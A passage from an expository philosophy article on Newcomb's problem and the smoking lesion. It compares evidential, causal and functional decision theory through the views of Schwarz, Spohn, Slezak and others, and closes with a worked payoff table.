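This works only if the description makes clear whose probabilities these are and when she has them. A predictor's record with other people does not by itself give Eve's probability. Her probabilities may also change as she deliberates. Huttegger notes that writers often assume the chances of a full box given each act stay fixed during deliberation, whereas Eells's defence of EDT requires them to move closer together. The same initial probabilities can therefore lead to different choices.

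In his chapter *Decision*, Jeffrey uses such changes in a person's probabilities to distinguish causes from symptoms. A correlation between two events doesn't show whether she thinks that one promotes the other or that something else promotes both. If he is right, a single set of figures leaves out part of how she understands her situation.

An author can stipulate any consistent probabilities, but a reasonable person might never have them. *Against Newcomb* (2025), a blog post, argues that Newcomb's problem never happens and that anyone who thinks she is facing it should reconsider. It quotes the philosopher J. L. Mackie as saying that the situation, as its authors intend it, "simply cannot occur".

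Schwarz replies that a player only has to believe that somebody has predicted her choice, and describes how she might. She swallows a pill that briefly stops her from forming memories. An experimenter then offers her a transparent box holding $10 and an opaque one holding $1,000 or nothing, with the winnings going to her favourite charity. He tells her she faced the same choice yesterday, also after taking the pill, and that he has filled the opaque box only if she took one box then. She has watched him make correct predictions about many other people. Schwarz thinks many players would be more than 80% confident he was telling the truth.

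That is more than enough for EDT to recommend one box. Suppose she is 80% confident in the story, and that people who take the pill repeat their choice only 60% of the time. The chance of a full box is then 16 percentage points higher if she takes one box. This is worth $160 to the charity, while taking both boxes adds $10. CDT recommends both boxes.

The pill also makes it easier to see which self-knowledge would matter, which the probabilities alone don't show. If the player knew everything about herself that had stayed the same overnight and influenced both choices, she would learn nothing more about yesterday's choice from today's. Knowing only her current mood wouldn't be enough.

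### How the predictor predicts

Pollock (2009), in *A resource-bounded agent addresses the newcomb problem*, argues that the standard arguments for one-boxing and two-boxing raise relevant points but are incomplete, and that attempts to complete them rely on incorrect principles of choice. He thinks that considering how the predictor makes the prediction can give us a more complete argument, which supports a form of CDT.

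The encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem* summarises Mackie's list of ways the predictor might succeed:

- A trapdoor removes the million if the player reaches for both boxes. She should take one.
- The predictor learns from her choices in earlier rounds. She should take one.
- She can shape her character before the predictor examines it. She should become a one-boxer.
- The earlier successes were luck. She should take both.
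- The predictor hypnotises players into making the predicted choice. Advice is then useless to her.

These causal details can change CDT's verdict even if the boxes, the payoffs and the predictor's record stay the same. Spohn (2012), who had been a firm two-boxer since 1976, uses this point in *Reversing 30 years of discussion* to argue that a follower of CDT should take one box. In the usual causal picture, some earlier factor influences both the prediction and the player's decision, so she decides too late to affect box B. Spohn suggests that her decision itself might be the common cause of the prediction and her act. If she was already committed to one-boxing when the predictor examined her, that commitment caused both the full box and her later act.

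Spohn's model is Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers somebody $10,000 if, by midnight, she intends to drink a toxin the next day that will make her ill for a few hours. She gets the money whether or not she then drinks it. Spohn's solution is to decide before midnight, refuse to reconsider, and then drink. He admits that Newcomb's player seems to decide only when she is in front of the boxes. But he thinks that by deliberating she may discover she was committed all along, just as people can believe there are no polar bears in Africa without ever having considered the question.

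If Spohn is right, the table's CDT entry for Newcomb's problem holds only for a player who decides after the prediction. But his argument is little help to someone already facing the boxes. If she was committed to one-boxing, she has no decision left to make, and if she wasn't, it is too late to influence the predictor. The argument is more useful to people who might meet a predictor later. The philosopher Simon Burgess explicitly divides his advice this way, recommending that people commit to one box before the predictor has finished gathering information and take both boxes afterwards.

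Spohn applies the same idea to smoking. If a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, a person with the desire should smoke. If the desire itself causes cancer, but not by making her smoke, he thinks she should neither have the desire nor smoke. This assumes that she can still get rid of the desire. If the desire has already done the damage, not smoking only deprives her of a pleasure.

So in these cases CDT may need only the causal story. EDT also needs the agent's self-knowledge, and the causal story determines which parts of that knowledge are relevant. For example, if the predictor uses an old diary, the agent may need to know about habits she has forgotten.

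### Newcomb's problem as an illusion

All these positions assume that a fuller description would have a right answer. Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, thinks instead that the description is clear but incoherent, so no choice is right. He cites a late remark by Jeffrey comparing Newcomb problems to Escher's staircase, which appears to climb continuously yet returns to its starting point. Slezak (2013), in *Realizing Newcomb's Problem*, defends the same view against Isaac Levi and Phyllis McKay, who think the puzzle arises from missing information.

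Slezak calls the predictor a demon and compares the problem to the liar paradox, the sentence that denies its own truth. His argument has three steps:

1. The player chooses the opposite of whatever the demon predicts.
2. The demon predicts whatever the player chooses.
3. Therefore the player chooses the opposite of whatever she chooses.

He thinks the demon hides this circle by making the problem look like a contest between two parties. In his view, the player is really playing a prisoner's dilemma against herself.

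The conclusion follows, but the first step describes only a player determined to prove the demon wrong, and it isn't part of Newcomb's problem. Carl takes both boxes whatever the demon has predicted. If the demon foresees this, the prediction is correct and Carl gets $1,000, so there is no contradiction.

Slezak's own proposed experiment makes the charge of incoherence harder to accept. Electrodes would detect brain activity that begins about 400 milliseconds before a person is conscious of deciding, and a computer would fill box B or leave it empty accordingly. He expects this to show that it is futile to include a prediction of one's own behaviour in deliberation. But if a laboratory can set up the problem, its description can't be contradictory. There would be a risk of contradiction if the player could see the prediction and was free to defy it, but in Newcomb's problem she can't see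 it.

### Cases as evidence against theories

Critics of EDT argue that it is wrong because it recommends refraining in the smoking lesion, which is clearly the wrong choice. A defender can answer that the critics have imagined a situation in which EDT recommends smoking. A reader who pictures Eve craving a cigarette may already be assuming she has the self-knowledge that makes EDT agree with CDT.

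This isn't enough to protect EDT, because a decision theory is supposed to cover every decision, so one situation in which it gives clearly bad advice refutes it. Schwarz makes this argument about the smoking lesion, and he thinks the situation must be coherent but needn't be realistic. Isaacs and Levinstein use the psychopath button to argue similarly against standard CDT. They think it recommends pressing the button in every version of the case, so one version in which pressing is irrational refutes it, even if pressing is rational in others. But the critic has to fill in the details and then ask for readers' judgements again, because their first judgements may have been about a different situation.

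One could object that judgements about cases are not evidence. To judge that Eve should smoke is to judge that she has decisive reasons for smoking, so any justification for that judgement must come from those reasons. On this view, cases only help us discover reasons. For example, the smoking lesion suggests that people shouldn't choose acts merely because they would be good news, but we should assess that principle independently of the case. We also shouldn't assume that a strong judgement reflects good reasons that nobody has yet identified, because people seldom get to check whether such judgements were right.

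A defender of cases can reply that we don't fully understand the principle until we apply it. Cooperating with an exact copy of oneself in a prisoner's dilemma also looks like choosing an act because it is good news, but many people think it is obviously right. They have to decide whether the principle forbids cooperating, and they may reasonably trust their judgment about the case more than they trust the principle.

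An incomplete description is a problem on either view. If readers want Eve to smoke because they imagine that she already feels her craving, their reason may be that smoking would tell her nothing new, which is a reason EDT accepts. So someone who uses cases only to discover reasons could still attribute the wrong reason to these readers.

### The smoking lesion rewritten

A well-posed version has to fix what Eve knows about her act, her desires and her theory, and the statistics have to be consistent with all of these. The following version adds figures and the missing self-knowledge to Schwarz's story of a gene that produces an overwhelming desire to smoke:

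- Half of all people have a lesion. Of these, 99% get cancer, compared with 1% of other people. Smoking does not affect anyone's risk.
- Avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000 to everybody. Smoking is worth $2,000,000 to people with the lesion and $1,000 to people without it.
- Nobody can tell which desire she has, either by introspection or by noticing which way she is leaning. She can find out only by acting.
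- The people in the statistics all follow EDT, know these facts and carry out their choices without slips. Everyone with the lesion has smoked, and everyone without it has refrained.
- Eve knows all this, and knows that she follows EDT and is like the people in the statistics. In fact, she does not have the lesion.

The article *Newcomb's problem* reports that some people would object that Eve isn't facing a decision problem if she doesn't know her own payoffs. Schwarz argues that the theories require her to have desires but not to know what they are.

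The statistics are now consistent with everyone following EDT. EDT values refraining at $990,000 for everyone. It values smoking at $2,010,000 for a person with the lesion, so she smokes, and at $11,000 for a person without it, so she refrains. Eve knows this pattern but not whether she has the lesion, so she gives each act a probability of 50%, and EDT can value both.

CDT and FDT keep her chance of having the lesion at 50% whichever act they evaluate, which makes her chance of cancer 50% too. The verdicts for Eve are:

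| | Smoke | Refrain | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | $11,000 | $990,000 | Refrain |
| CDT | $501,000 | $500,000 | Smoke |
| FDT | $501,000 | $500,000 | Smoke |

All three theories recommend smoking to people with the lesion. They disagree only about people without it, who have a 1% risk of cancer whether or not they smoke. In this second group, those who follow CDT or FDT get $1,000 worth of pleasure from smoking, which Eve gives up.
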